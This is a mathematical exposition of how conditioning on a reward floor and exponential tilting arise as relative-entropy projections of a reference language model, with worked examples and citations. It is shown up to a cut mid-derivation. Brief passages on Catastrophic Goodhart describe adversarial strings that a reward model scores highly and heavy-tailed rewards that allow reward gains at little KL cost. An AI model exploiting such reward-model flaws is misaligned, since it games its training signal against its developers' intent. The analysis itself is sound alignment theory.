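# Conditioning on a Reward Threshold and Exponential Tilting as Relative-Entropy Projections

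## The reference model, the reward and relative entropy

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible response. Developers often want to shift this distribution toward responses that score well on some numerical measure, while keeping most of what the original model does well, such as fluent prose and general knowledge. The original distribution is the reference model, $P$, and the score of a response $x$ is its reward, $r(x)$, where higher is better. The problem of changing a distribution just enough to satisfy a constraint is much older than language models, and most of the theory comes from statistics and information theory.

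Given a model and a reward $r$, we can constrain the model's outputs in two ways. A floor constraint requires $r \ge t$ with probability one, so that no output scores below $t$. A mean constraint requires only that the average reward equal $m$, so poor outputs may still appear as long as good ones offset them.

Both requests appear in current work on language models. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) starts from the problem of making a model helpful while keeping a harm score, the cost, at or below zero for every possible response. The paper calls this problem hard to solve with neural networks and relaxes it to require only that the expected cost stay at or below zero. Since a cost is a reward with its sign flipped, this replaces a floor constraint with a mean constraint. *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models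 at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) keeps the stricter request. Its method tracks how much of a safety budget remains as the model generates each token, and the paper proves that the idealised version is safe with probability approaching one. In the experiments, the safety rate was 100% with Beaver-7B-v3 but 91.04% with Alpaca-7B, so a practical implementation can fall well short of the theorem's guarantee.

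Many distributions satisfy either request. For example, a model that always returns its single highest-scoring answer meets any achievable floor, but it is useless for most purposes. The usual choice is the distribution closest to $P$, which requires a measure of closeness.

### Density ratio and relative entropy

Let $Q$ be a candidate for the new distribution. The density ratio $Q(x)/P(x)$ is the number of times more likely an output is under $Q$ than under $P$. Relative entropy, also called Kullback–Leibler divergence or KL, is the average of the logarithm of that ratio, with the average taken under $Q$:

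$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\Vert P)=\sum_x Q(x)\,\log\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}.$$

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. For continuous outputs an integral replaces the sum.

Suppose a prompt has only three possible outputs, A, B and C. The reference model mostly gives A, and the new distribution moves half of A's probability to C.

| Output | $P$ | $Q$ | Density ratio | $Q \times \log(\text{ratio})$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
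| A | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.208 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.4 | 4 | 0.555 |

The last column adds up to 0.347 nats. Individual terms can be negative, as A's is here, but the total is never negative and equals zero only when $Q$ and $P$ are the same distribution.

Tallman and West (2022), in *On Entropic Tilting and Predictive Conditioning*, offer a way to interpret a KL value. If an observer has to judge whether a single output came from $Q$ or $P$, the log density ratio at that output is the strength of the evidence for $Q$, and KL is the average strength when $Q$ is the source. A value of 0.347 nats corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 1.41, which would move an observer from even odds to a probability of 59% for $Q$. The change in the table is therefore hard to detect from a single response, though a few dozen responses would reveal it.

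### Why the new distribution comes first

Relative entropy is not symmetric. Swapping the two distributions in the table gives 0.277 instead of 0.347. That gap is small, but if only one of the distributions gives an outcome zero probability, relative entropy is infinite in one order and can still be finite in the other.

Suppose $Q$ gives some probability to a fourth output, D, which has probability zero under $P$. Then the density ratio at D is infinite, and so is $\mathrm{KL}(Q\Vert P)$. Now suppose $Q$ instead gives A probability zero and shares the probability between B and C in their old proportions, 0.75 to 0.25. The term for A is zero, by the convention that $0\log 0=0$. B and C each become 2.5 times as likely, so the divergence is $\log 2.5$, or 0.916 nats. With the new distribution as first argument, the divergence is therefore infinite if $Q$ includes outputs that the reference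 model never produces, but finite if $Q$ only excludes outputs that the reference model does produce.

$\mathrm{KL}(Q\Vert P)$ is the right order for this purpose. $Q$ should stay within what the reference model $P$ can produce, because $P$ is the only guarantee that an output is sensible text, but $Q$ must be able to drop some of those outputs. In the opposite order, $\mathrm{KL}(P\Vert Q)$, dropping A would make the divergence infinite. Every distribution that met a floor constraint would then be infinitely far from $P$ whenever $P$ gave any probability to outputs below the floor.

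Language models rarely give any string a probability of exactly zero, but the relative-entropy penalty can be large even when the probability is positive. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched for token strings that a reward model would score highly. The best one had a log-probability of about −1,340 under the Llama chat model they used as the reference. A model that copied the reference 99% of the time and produced this string the other 1% would have a relative entropy of 13.35 nats to the reference.

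The penalty term in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method of training a model on human preferences, has the same order. Du and colleagues write it with the trained model first and the reference second. The labels "forward" and "reverse" KL don't reliably indicate the order, so it is safer to look at the arguments. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, use both labels, in different places, for a divergence with the new model first.

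### Convex constraint sets and the I-projection

A constraint defines a set $\mathcal{C}$ of acceptable distributions. The set is convex if every mixture of two members is also a member. To sample from a mixture, we toss a (possibly biased) coin to decide which of the two distributions to sample from. Floor constraints give convex sets because if two models never score below $t$, neither does their mixture. Mean constraints do too, because the mixture's average reward lies between the two models' averages, so if both averages equal $m$, so does the mixture's.

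Csiszár (1975), in *I-Divergence Geometry of Probability Distributions and Minimization Problems*, called the member $Q^*$ of a convex set that minimises $\mathrm{KL}(Q\Vert P)$ the I-projection. Csiszár showed that relative entropy behaves in several respects like the square of an ordinary distance, although it is not strictly a distance, because it is not symmetric and violates the triangle inequality. Finding $Q^*$ therefore resembles projecting a point onto a convex body in ordinary geometry, which is where the name comes from.

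In ordinary space, the lines from the foot of that perpendicular to the outside point and to any other point of the body meet at a right angle or a wider one. The squared distance between those two points is therefore at least the sum of the squares of the other two sides. Csiszár's Pythagorean inequality is the same statement for relative entropy:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\Vert P)\;\ge\;\mathrm{KL}(Q\Vert Q^*)+\mathrm{KL}(Q^*\Vert P)\qquad\text{for every } Q \text{ in } \mathcal{C}.$$

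In words, the divergence of any acceptable distribution from the reference model is at least its divergence from the projection plus the projection's own divergence from the reference model. Csiszár and Shields (2004), in *Information Theory and Statistics*, a tutorial restricted to finite sets of outputs, prove it in a few lines. Start at $Q^*$ and mix in a small share of $Q$. The mixture stays in $\mathcal{C}$, and $Q^*$ is the closest member, so the divergence from $P$ cannot fall as the share grows from zero. Its slope at zero works out to

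$$\sum_x Q(x)\log\frac{Q^*(x)}{P(x)}-\mathrm{KL}(Q^*\Vert P),$$

which therefore cannot be negative. The sum on the left equals $\mathrm{KL}(Q\Vert P)-\mathrm{KL}(Q\Vert Q^*)$, because the logarithms of $Q$ cancel, and rearranging gives the inequality. The converse holds as well: a member of $\mathcal{C}$ that satisfies the inequality against every other member is the projection.

The three-output example can be used to check the inequality. Let $\mathcal{C}$ be all distributions that give C a probability of at least 0.4. The closest to $P$ is $Q^*=(0.4,\,0.2,\,0.4)$, which keeps A twice as likely as B and is 0.311 nats from $P$. The $Q$ in the table is also in $\mathcal{C}$. It is 0.035 nats from $Q^*$ and 0.347 nats from $P$, which equals $0.035+0.311$ apart from rounding. The inequality is an equality here because this $Q$ gives C exactly 0.4. The distribution $(0.2,\,0.2,\,0.6)$, which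 gives C more than 0.4, is 0.105 nats from $Q^*$ and 0.774 nats from $P$, well above $0.105+0.311=0.416$.

If a trained model meets the constraint and its divergence from the reference model is within 0.035 nats of the smallest possible, then its divergence from the ideal distribution is at most 0.035 nats. This would not follow for an arbitrary measure of closeness.

A convex set never has two different closest members. Another identity from Csiszár's paper, the counterpart of the parallelogram law, shows why. If $M$ is the even mixture of $Q_1$ and $Q_2$, then

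$$\mathrm{KL}(Q_1\Vert P)+\mathrm{KL}(Q_2\Vert P)=2\,\mathrm{KL}(M\Vert P)+\mathrm{KL}(Q_1\Vert M)+\mathrm{KL}(Q_2\Vert M).$$

Suppose $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ were different and tied for closest, at a finite divergence. The last two terms would be positive, so $M$ would be closer to $P$ than either, and $M$ belongs to the set because the set is convex. Without convexity, ties are possible. For example, the requirement that a model always give the same answer is not convex, and if $P$ splits evenly between two answers, the two models that always give one of them are tied for closest at a divergence of $\log 2$. This argument does not prove that a closest member exists, which requires separate conditions.

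The closest distribution under a floor constraint is the conditioned distribution, $P$ restricted to outputs that reach the floor. Under a mean constraint it is, when it exists, the tilted distribution, $P$ reweighted by an exponential of the reward. Both are I-projections in Csiszár's sense, though some writers use the name only for the tilted one. Khalifa and colleagues treat both kinds of constraint as one problem. In their example, every text must be about sports and half of the texts must mention a female character. They express the first requirement as a mean constraint too, because a yes-or-no feature has mean 1 only if every output has it. A floor constraint is likewise a mean constraint that requires the yes-or-no feature $r \ge t$ to have mean 1.

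### Notation

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $P$, $Q$ | Reference model; any candidate for the new distribution |
| $t$, $m$ | Reward floor; required average reward |
| $p_t$ | Floor probability: the chance under $P$ that $r\ge t$ |
| $P_t$ | Conditioned distribution: $P$ given that $r\ge t$ |
| $\lambda$ | Tilt strength |
| $Q_\lambda$ | Tilted distribution: $P$ reweighted by $e^{\lambda r}$ and normalised |
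| $\Lambda(\lambda)$ | Log-moment function: the log of the average of $e^{\lambda r}$ under $P$ |

Much of the machine-learning literature uses $\beta$ where this table has $\lambda$, but with two opposite meanings. In Du and colleagues' work, $\beta$ multiplies the KL penalty, so $\lambda=1/\beta$ and a large $\beta$ keeps the model near the reference. In *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) and *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026), $\beta$ multiplies the reward inside the exponential, so $\lambda=\beta$ and a large $\beta$ moves the model away from the reference. Units also vary. Csiszár and Shields use base-two logarithms, which give relative entropy in bits, and one bit is 0.693 nats.

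### Light and heavy upper tails

The largest increase in average reward possible for a given amount of relative entropy depends heavily on how often the reference model produces extremely high scores. The upper tail of the reward is the probability under $P$ that $r$ exceeds a level $u$, as $u$ grows.

A reward with an exponential distribution can have upper tail $e^{-u}$, so the probability of exceeding $u$ falls by a factor of about 2.7 with each extra point of reward. A reward with a Pareto distribution can have upper tail $u^{-3}$ for $u\ge 1$, so this probability falls by a factor of eight each time $u$ doubles. At $u=10$ the tails are 0.000045 and 0.001. At $u=40$ the exponential tail is about $4\times10^{-18}$, while the Pareto tail is about 0.000016, or one output in 64,000.

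Kwa and colleagues call a distribution heavy-tailed if its upper tail, multiplied by $e^{su}$, grows without limit for every positive $s$. The Pareto reward is heavy-tailed because any growing exponential eventually outgrows $u^3$. The exponential reward is light-tailed because $e^{su}e^{-u}$ shrinks to zero whenever $s$ is below 1. The same difference appears in the log-moment function, which is infinite at every positive $\lambda$ for the Pareto reward, while for the exponential reward $\Lambda(\lambda)=-\log(1-\lambda)$ is finite for positive $\lambda$ below 1 and infinite from 1 upward. The exponential is a borderline light-tailed distribution, since many familiar ones, including the normal, have a finite $\Lambda$ everywhere.

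With a heavy-tailed reward, the average can therefore rise a lot while the relative entropy stays small. The Pareto reward, for example, has an average of 1.5 under $P$. If $Q$ samples from $P$ 99.9% of the time and from $P_{1000}$, the outputs that score at least 1,000, the remaining 0.1%, the average doubles to 3. $Q$ makes those top outputs about a million times more likely, but they are still so rare that its divergence from $P$ is only about 0.013 nats. If the threshold is a million and the share is one in a million, the average is again 3 and the divergence falls to 0.00003 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reward is heavy-tailed under $P$, some distribution has an average reward above any chosen number and a divergence from $P$ below any chosen positive number. If the tail is light, a limit on the divergence also limits the average reward. For the exponential reward, the same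 0.1% mixture doubles the average from 1 to 2, but the divergence is about 0.99 nats, more than seventy times as large as for the Pareto reward.

No real language model has a strictly heavy-tailed reward, because a maximum length allows only finitely many outputs, so the reward has a largest value and $\Lambda$ is finite everywhere. Kwa and colleagues therefore call a reward effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over the range it covers. They scored 16,000 short sequences from a Llama chat model with Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, and found a roughly normal distribution, hence a light tail. The results for the same reward model on sequences of random tokens were less clear, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

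## Requiring every output to reach a reward floor

A floor constraint divides the possible outputs into those that pass, with $r(x)\ge t$, and those that fail. Many distributions produce only passing outputs. The closest of them to the reference model is the conditioned distribution, which drops the failing outputs and scales up the rest until their probabilities add up to 1:

$$P_t(x)=\begin{cases}P(x)/p_t & \text{if } r(x)\ge t,\\[2pt] 0 & \text{if } r(x)<t.\end{cases}$$

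The floor probability $p_t$ is the chance that an output of the reference model passes. Rejection sampling, which draws from $P$ until an output passes, produces a draw from $P_t$.

### Proof and cost

Let $Q$ be any distribution that never produces a failing output. On passing outputs $P(x)=p_t\,P_t(x)$, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\Vert P)=\sum_{r(x)\ge t}Q(x)\log\frac{Q(x)}{p_t\,P_t(x)}=\mathrm{KL}(Q\Vert P_t)-\log p_t.$$

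The factor $p_t$ comes out of the sum because $Q$'s probabilities on passing outputs add up to 1. The term $-\log p_t$ is the same for every $Q$. The other term, $\mathrm{KL}(Q\Vert P_t)$, is never negative and equals zero only when $Q=P_t$. The conditioned distribution is therefore the only minimiser, and its divergence from the reference model is $-\log p_t$.

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives this proof for rewards that take only the values 0 and 1. The proof covers every floor because it uses only whether an output passes. *Strictly Constrained Generative Modeling via Split Augmented Langevin Sampling* (2025) states the same projection for continuous outputs, but its printed proof gives the minimum as $p_t$ instead of $-\log p_t$. That cannot be right, because the minimum would then be larger for an easy floor than for a hard one.

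If one output in ten reaches the floor, $p_t=0.1$ and the relative entropy is $\log 10$, or 2.30 nats. If one in a thousand does, the relative entropy is 6.91 nats. Each further factor of ten adds 2.30 nats, so a floor that only one output in a million reaches requires just 13.8 nats.

Dymetman uses an example with five outputs, which have probabilities 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25 under the reference model. The first three meet the reward floor, so $p_t=0.5$. The conditioned distribution $P_t$ gives them probabilities 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36, and its divergence from the reference model is 0.693 nats. A model that always returns the first output also meets the floor, but its divergence from the reference model is $-\log 0.10$, or 2.303 nats. The difference of 1.609 nats is this model's divergence from $P_t$. For a general convex set, Csiszár's Pythagorean inequality shows that the divergence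 from the projection is at most the excess over the minimum divergence from the reference model, and under a floor constraint the two are equal.

A method can make every output reach the floor without sampling from $P_t$. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) discusses a ban on a single word. Removing the word from the model's options at each step and rescaling the other probabilities ensures that the word never appears, but in general it doesn't give the conditioned distribution.

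For example, suppose a text starts with "red" or "blue", each with probability 0.5, and the banned word comes next 90% of the time after "red" but only 10% of the time after "blue". Half of all texts pass, and nine-tenths of those start with "blue", so $P_t$ starts with "blue" 90% of the time. Word-by-word removal acts only after the model has chosen the first word, so its outputs still start with "blue" only half the time. Its divergence from the reference model is 1.204 nats, compared with 0.693 for $P_t$. Conditioning doubles the probability of passing texts with either first word, while removal multiplies the probability of those starting with "red" by ten, from 5% to 50%, and of those starting with "blue" by only 1.1.

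### A constant density ratio

The density ratio $P_t(x)/P(x)$ is zero for outputs below the floor and $1/p_t$ for outputs at or above it. Every passing output becomes more likely by the same factor, so their relative odds stay the same. In Dymetman's example, the second output is 2.2 times as likely as the first, both before and after conditioning.

Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, chose the conditioned distribution as a training target for this reason. They worked on theorem proving in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each proof, so the reward is 1 for a valid proof and 0 otherwise. Reinforcement learning on such rewards often makes models more accurate on a single attempt but less varied over many. Variety matters because the only proofs of a hard theorem may be ones the model rarely finds. Conditioning removes the wrong attempts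 without changing how likely rare proofs are relative to common ones.

Because the ratio is constant, $P_t$ also doesn't favor outputs that exceed the floor by more. An output that scores $t+0.01$ gets the same factor as one that scores $t+100$. If the reference model produces mediocre passing outputs a thousand times as often as excellent ones, so does $P_t$.

The upper tail keeps its shape for the same reason. For any level $u\ge t$,

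$$P_t(r>u)=\frac{P(r>u)}{p_t}.$$

For the Pareto reward from the previous section, with upper tail $u^{-3}$, one output in a thousand reaches a floor of 10. Imposing this floor raises the fraction of outputs scoring above 40 from one in 64,000 under the reference model to one in 64 under $P_t$, and raises the average reward from 1.5 to 15. For the exponential reward, with upper tail $e^{-u}$, the floor that one output in a thousand reaches is only 6.91, and imposing it raises the average from 1 to 7.91. In both cases, the relative entropy of $P_t$ from the reference model is 6.91 nats, because it depends only on $p_t$. The derivation doesn't use the log-moment function, so it also holds for heavy-tailed rewards.

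The factor $1/p_t$ also limits how much more likely conditioning can make a bad output. If the reference model produces some kind of bad output with probability $\delta$, the conditioned distribution produces it with probability at most $\delta/p_t$. With $p_t=0.001$, a failure that occurs once in a million outputs can become at most as common as once in a thousand. It reaches that limit if every output with the failure passes the floor, as might happen when the reward doesn't detect the flaw.

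### Other measures of closeness

Relative entropy is one of a family of measures called f-divergences. Each uses a convex function $f$ with $f(1)=0$ and averages $f$ of the density ratio under the reference model:

$$D_f(Q\Vert P)=\sum_x P(x)\,f\!\left(\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}\right).$$

The choice $f(u)=u\log u$ gives relative entropy, $f(u)=(u-1)^2$ gives the chi-squared divergence, and $f(u)=|u-1|/2$ gives total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to the same event. The conditioned distribution minimises all of these when every output must reach the reward floor, so the choice of relative entropy matters less here than it might seem.

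The proof uses Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average. Suppose $Q$ never fails. On failing outputs the density ratio is zero, and these contribute $(1-p_t)f(0)$ whatever $Q$ is. On passing outputs the ratio may vary, but its average under $P_t$ is always

$$\sum_{r(x)\ge t}P_t(x)\,\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}=\frac{1}{p_t}\sum_{r(x)\ge t}Q(x)=\frac{1}{p_t}.$$

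Jensen's inequality then gives

$$D_f(Q\Vert P)\;\ge\;(1-p_t)\,f(0)+p_t\,f\!\left(\frac{1}{p_t}\right),$$

and $P_t$ attains this bound because its ratio is constant on passing outputs. *On Relations Between the Relative entropy and χ²-Divergence, Generalizations and Applications* (2020) gives the right-hand side as the f-divergence of any conditioned distribution, and notes that Csiszár was apparently the first to use the special case $-\log p_t$ explicitly. The chi-squared value is $1/p_t-1$, which is 9 for $p_t=0.1$ and 999 for $p_t=0.001$.

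The result requires $f(0)$ to be finite, which excludes relative entropy with its arguments in the opposite order, for which $f(u)=-\log u$. Uniqueness also requires that $f$ have no straight stretches that allow ties, and the $f$ for total variation distance has such stretches. In the five-output example, moving all the probability of the failing outputs onto the first output gives $(0.60, 0.22, 0.18, 0, 0)$. This distribution and $P_t$ both have a total variation distance of 0.5 from the reference model, but its relative entropy is 1.075 nats, compared with 0.693 for $P_t$.

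Rényi divergences are a different family, in which the order $\alpha$ sets how much weight large density ratios receive:

$$D_\alpha(Q\Vert P)=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log\sum_x Q(x)^\alpha P(x)^{1-\alpha}.$$

Continuity supplies the values at three special orders. Order 1 is relative entropy, order infinity is the log of the largest density ratio, and order 0 is the negative log of the probability that $P$ gives to the outputs $Q$ can produce. For the conditioned distribution, each passing output contributes $P(x)\,p_t^{-\alpha}$ to the sum, so the sum is $p_t^{1-\alpha}$ and

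$$D_\alpha(P_t\Vert P)=\frac{(1-\alpha)\log p_t}{\alpha-1}=-\log p_t.$$

Van Erven and Harremoës (2012) point out in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* that the order of the Rényi divergence cancels. This is because all of $P_t$'s outputs have the same density ratio, so there are no larger ratios to weigh more heavily.

No other distribution that meets the floor has a lower Rényi divergence from $P$ at any order. Van Erven and Harremoës prove that Rényi divergence never decreases as the order increases, so its value at order 0 is a lower bound for its value at every other order. A distribution that meets the floor produces only passing outputs, which have total probability $p_t$ under $P$, so its order-0 divergence is at least $-\log p_t$.

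Most distributions, unlike $P_t$, have different divergences at different orders, so their average log density ratio differs from their largest. The previous section's mixture, which takes 0.1% of its outputs from those with a Pareto reward of at least 1,000, has a relative entropy of only 0.013 nats. But its largest density ratio is about a million, so its divergence at order infinity is 13.8 nats.

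### Setting the floor

A developer can set $t$ to an absolute score or to a quantile of the reference model's scores. An absolute score guarantees every output the same minimum score, but the relative entropy from the reference model varies with the prompt, since $p_t$ is the reference model's pass rate on that prompt. Suppose the model passes 90% of the time on half of the prompts and 0.1% of the time on the other half. The relative entropy then averages 3.51 nats across prompts, and nearly all of it comes from the hard prompts. Calculating it from the overall pass rate of about 45% would give only 0.80 nats.

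With a quantile, the developer fixes $p_t$ and lets the threshold vary between prompts. Keeping the top tenth of outputs gives a relative entropy of 2.30 nats on every prompt, but on a hard prompt the whole top tenth may be wrong. An absolute floor therefore suits rewards with a natural pass mark, such as the verdict of a proof checker. A quantile suits a learned reward model whose scores are useful mainly for ranking, because the quantile depends only on their order. When many outputs share a score, there may be no threshold that keeps exactly the chosen fraction. For example, if a pass-or-fail reward accepts 35% of outputs, no threshold keeps only the top tenth.

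If $p_t=0$, the formula for $P_t$ divides by zero. If no output reaches the floor, no distribution meets the constraint. If some outputs reach the floor but the reference model produces them with probability zero, every distribution that meets the constraint is at infinite divergence, so none is closest. Csiszár's existence theorem excludes both cases because it requires at least one member of the constraint set to be at finite divergence. With continuous outputs, $p_t=0$ is common when the requirement is an exact equality. For example, a model that generates two independent normal numbers produces a pair that sums to exactly 1 with probability zero.

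Language models assign some probability to every token, so $p_t$ is positive whenever any text of permitted length reaches the floor, but it may be too small to be useful. If the only passing text were the string that Kwa and colleagues found, which has a log-probability of about −1,340, the relative entropy would be about 1,340 nats. A developer who draws 1,000 outputs and sees none pass can conclude with 95% confidence that $p_t$ is below about 0.003, and therefore that the relative entropy is at least 5.8 nats, but can't put an upper limit on it from that sample.

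### The floor as a mean constraint

Let $\phi(x)$ be 1 if $r(x)\ge t$ and 0 otherwise. The floor constraint on $r$ is then a mean constraint on $\phi$, with a required mean of 1. This is much stricter than requiring $r$ to average $t$, which would allow many outputs below the floor.

The closest distribution under a mean constraint normally has a density ratio proportional to an exponential of the constrained quantity, here $e^{\lambda\phi(x)}$. An exponential is never zero, so no finite $\lambda$ removes the failing outputs. As an exception, Csiszár's theorem on mean constraints allows the density ratio to be zero on a set of outputs if every distribution in the constraint set at finite divergence gives that set probability zero. The failing outputs form such a set. On the passing outputs $\phi$ is always 1, so the exponential is constant and cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to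 add up to 1, leaving $P_t$.

Writing the floor in this way also gives the price of a less strict requirement. Suppose a fraction $\mu$ of outputs must pass, with $\mu$ above $p_t$. The closest distribution keeps the relative odds within the passing outputs and within the failing ones, and changes only the split between them. Dymetman gives its cost as

$$\mu\log\frac{\mu}{p_t}+(1-\mu)\log\frac{1-\mu}{1-p_t}.$$

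With $p_t=0.001$, the minimum relative entropy is 5.89 nats for a pass rate of 90%, 6.78 for 99% and 6.91 for 100%. Accepting one failure in a hundred lowers this by only about 0.13 nats, so relative entropy alone gives little reason to stop at 99%. However, training a model to pass every time is much harder than training it to pass 99% of the time.

### Pointwise constraints in controlled text generation

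Khalifa and colleagues (2020) distinguished pointwise constraints, which every individual text must meet, from distributional constraints, which apply to the statistics of the whole set of texts. For pointwise constraints alone, they derived a target equal to the original model's probability multiplied by 1 if the text meets the constraints and 0 if it doesn't, with no exponential factor. This target is $P_t$ before rescaling.

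They tested 17 pointwise constraints on GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. Nine required a particular word, four required at least one word from a list, and four required that a classifier assign the text to a class such as "very positive". The paper reports how often GPT-2 produced each single word unprompted, and applying $-\log p_t$ to these frequencies gives the smallest possible divergence.

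| Required word | Frequency under GPT-2 | Smallest possible divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| US | 0.7% | 4.96 |
| amazing | 0.1% | 6.91 |
| Paris | 0.05% | 7.60 |
| Wikileaks | 0.008% | 9.43 |
| amusing | 0.006% | 9.72 |

Khalifa and colleagues then trained models to approximate these targets. After 30,000 training steps, the average pass rate was still rising but remained below 100%. They also trained a model that generates Wikipedia-style biographies to write only about people in one profession, half of them women. The share of biographies about the required profession reached 92.9% for sports but only 74.7% for science, which had started at 1.2%.

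One comparison method treated the unscaled target probability as a reward to maximise instead of a distribution to match. Under the "very positive" constraint, all 10,000 samples from the resulting model passed, but they had none of GPT-2's variety. Each was the same sentence thanking readers for supporting journalism.

Later papers from overlapping groups of researchers use other names for the same distribution. Kim and colleagues call it the gold model, and Dymetman, a co-author of all the earlier papers in this line, calls it the filtered model. In a 2026 paper, Dymetman describes the filtered model as the unique distribution closest to the base model in relative entropy among those that produce only valid outputs. Dymetman contrasts this with training that maximises the pass rate alone. A model that repeats one correct answer has the same perfect pass rate as a model that gives all the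 correct answers in their original proportions, but the two differ in their divergence from the base model.

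## Requiring a given average reward

Under a mean constraint, the closest distribution to $P$ keeps every output that $P$ can produce, and shifts probability smoothly from low rewards to high ones. It is the tilted distribution:

$$Q_\lambda(x)=\frac{P(x)\,e^{\lambda r(x)}}{\sum_y P(y)\,e^{\lambda r(y)}}=P(x)\,e^{\lambda r(x)-\Lambda(\lambda)}.$$

If one output's reward is one point higher than another's, tilting multiplies the ratio of its probability to the other's by $e^{\lambda}$, however high or low the two rewards are. At $\lambda=0$ the tilted distribution is $P$. Adding a constant to every reward has no effect, because normalising cancels it. Doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling $\lambda$.

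Physicists call $Q_\lambda$ a Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and statisticians call the set of tilts an exponential family. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) traces the same formula through control theory, reinforcement learning and language-model training, where researchers largely rediscovered it independently.

### Proof and cost

The proof assumes that some $\lambda$ gives $Q_\lambda$ an average reward of exactly $m$, which fails for some rewards. The log density ratio of a tilt is a straight-line function of the reward, $\log(Q_\lambda/P)=\lambda r-\Lambda(\lambda)$. Let $Q$ be any distribution with a well-defined average reward and a finite divergence from $P$. Splitting its log density ratio at $Q_\lambda$ gives

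$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\Vert P)=\mathbb{E}_Q\!\left[\log\frac{Q}{Q_\lambda}\right]+\mathbb{E}_Q\!\left[\log\frac{Q_\lambda}{P}\right]=\mathrm{KL}(Q\Vert Q_\lambda)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_Q[r]-\Lambda(\lambda).$$

Every $Q$ that meets the constraint has $\mathbb{E}_Q[r]=m$, so the last two terms are the same for all of them. Only $\mathrm{KL}(Q\Vert Q_\lambda)$ varies, and it is zero only when $Q=Q_\lambda$. The tilt is therefore the unique minimiser, and its divergence from the reference model is

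$$\mathrm{KL}(Q_\lambda\Vert P)=\lambda m-\Lambda(\lambda).$$

As with a floor, the Pythagorean inequality becomes an equality. If a distribution has the required average reward, its relative entropy to the original distribution exceeds the minimum by exactly its divergence from the tilt. Csiszár proved this for several averages at once, with a separate multiplier for each inside the exponential. A developer could use this to fix both average helpfulness and average length.

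In the earlier three-output example, $P$ gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If their rewards are 0, 1 and 2, the average reward under $P$ is 0.5. Tilting raises this average to 1 when $e^{\lambda}=\sqrt6$, or $\lambda=0.896$, which gives probabilities of about 0.31, 0.38 and 0.31. The log-moment function at this $\lambda$ is 0.660, so the tilted distribution's relative entropy with respect to $P$ is $0.896-0.660=0.236$ nats.

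The distribution $(0.4,\,0.2,\,0.4)$ also has an average reward of 1. It is the closest distribution to $P$ that gives C a probability of at least 0.4, but the tilt is closer to $P$ and has the same average. The distribution's divergence from $P$ is 0.311 nats, which is 0.075 more than the tilt's, and this difference equals its divergence from the tilt.

### At least $m$ instead of exactly $m$

Developers usually want an average of at least $m$. If $m$ is above the reference model's own average, this makes no difference. The tilt that reaches $m$ then has a positive $\lambda$, so any $Q$ with $\mathbb{E}_Q[r]\ge m$ satisfies

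$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\Vert P)\ge\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_Q[r]-\Lambda(\lambda)\ge\lambda m-\Lambda(\lambda),$$

and only $Q_\lambda$ attains the bound. A distribution that overshoots the target pays for the overshoot.

If $m$ is at or below the reference average, the reference model $P$ already meets "at least $m$", so the closest distribution is $P$ itself and the divergence is zero. Meeting "exactly $m$" when $m$ is below the average would need a negative $\lambda$, which favors lower-reward outputs. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Information Projection and Large Deviation* (2016) prove both cases, and also that no distribution at finite divergence qualifies when $m$ exceeds the largest reward.

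### Finding the tilt strength

The remaining task is to find the $\lambda$ that produces the required average. Differentiating the log-moment function gives

$$\Lambda'(\lambda)=\frac{\sum_x r(x)\,P(x)\,e^{\lambda r(x)}}{\sum_x P(x)\,e^{\lambda r(x)}}=\mathbb{E}_{Q_\lambda}[r],$$

so the equation to solve is $\Lambda'(\lambda)=m$. A second differentiation gives the variance of the reward under $Q_\lambda$. That is positive unless every output has the same reward, so $\Lambda'$ always increases and the equation has at most one root. A simple search is enough: try a value, raise it if the average is too low and lower it if the average is too high.

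There are too many possible texts to sum over, so the average must be estimated from samples. Khalifa and colleagues draw a large batch from the reference model once and weight each text by $e^{\lambda r}$. The weighted average of the rewards estimates $\Lambda'(\lambda)$ at every $\lambda$ from the same batch, so they can search for $\lambda$ without generating more text. They stop when the squared gap to the target falls below 0.01, which allows an error of nearly ten percentage points for a single yes-or-no feature.

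Reweighting can't raise the average above the best reward in the batch. If one output in a thousand passes a test, a batch of 500 has a 61% chance of containing no passing output, and then the estimated pass rate is zero for every $\lambda$.

The root $\lambda$ is also the rate at which the minimum relative entropy, $\lambda m-\Lambda(\lambda)$, increases with the required average $m$, in nats per point of reward. Differentiating this expression with respect to $m$ leaves only $\lambda$, because the terms from the change in $\lambda$ cancel. In the three-output example, the rate is zero at the reference average of 0.5 and 0.896 at an average of 1, so the same small increase in average reward requires more additional relative entropy at 1 than at 0.5.

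### Target mean, KL budget and penalty coefficient

Most people who train language models fix a coefficient $\beta$ and maximise the average reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence. Few fix an average reward. Some fix a KL budget and maximise the average reward within it, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, describes much of the research as a study of how to use a "KL budget". For a single prompt, all three approaches lead to the same family of tilts.

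Suppose the budget is $\Delta=\mathrm{KL}(Q_\lambda\Vert P)$ for some positive $\lambda$, and let $m$ be the average reward of that tilt. Rearranging the identity for any $Q$ within the budget gives

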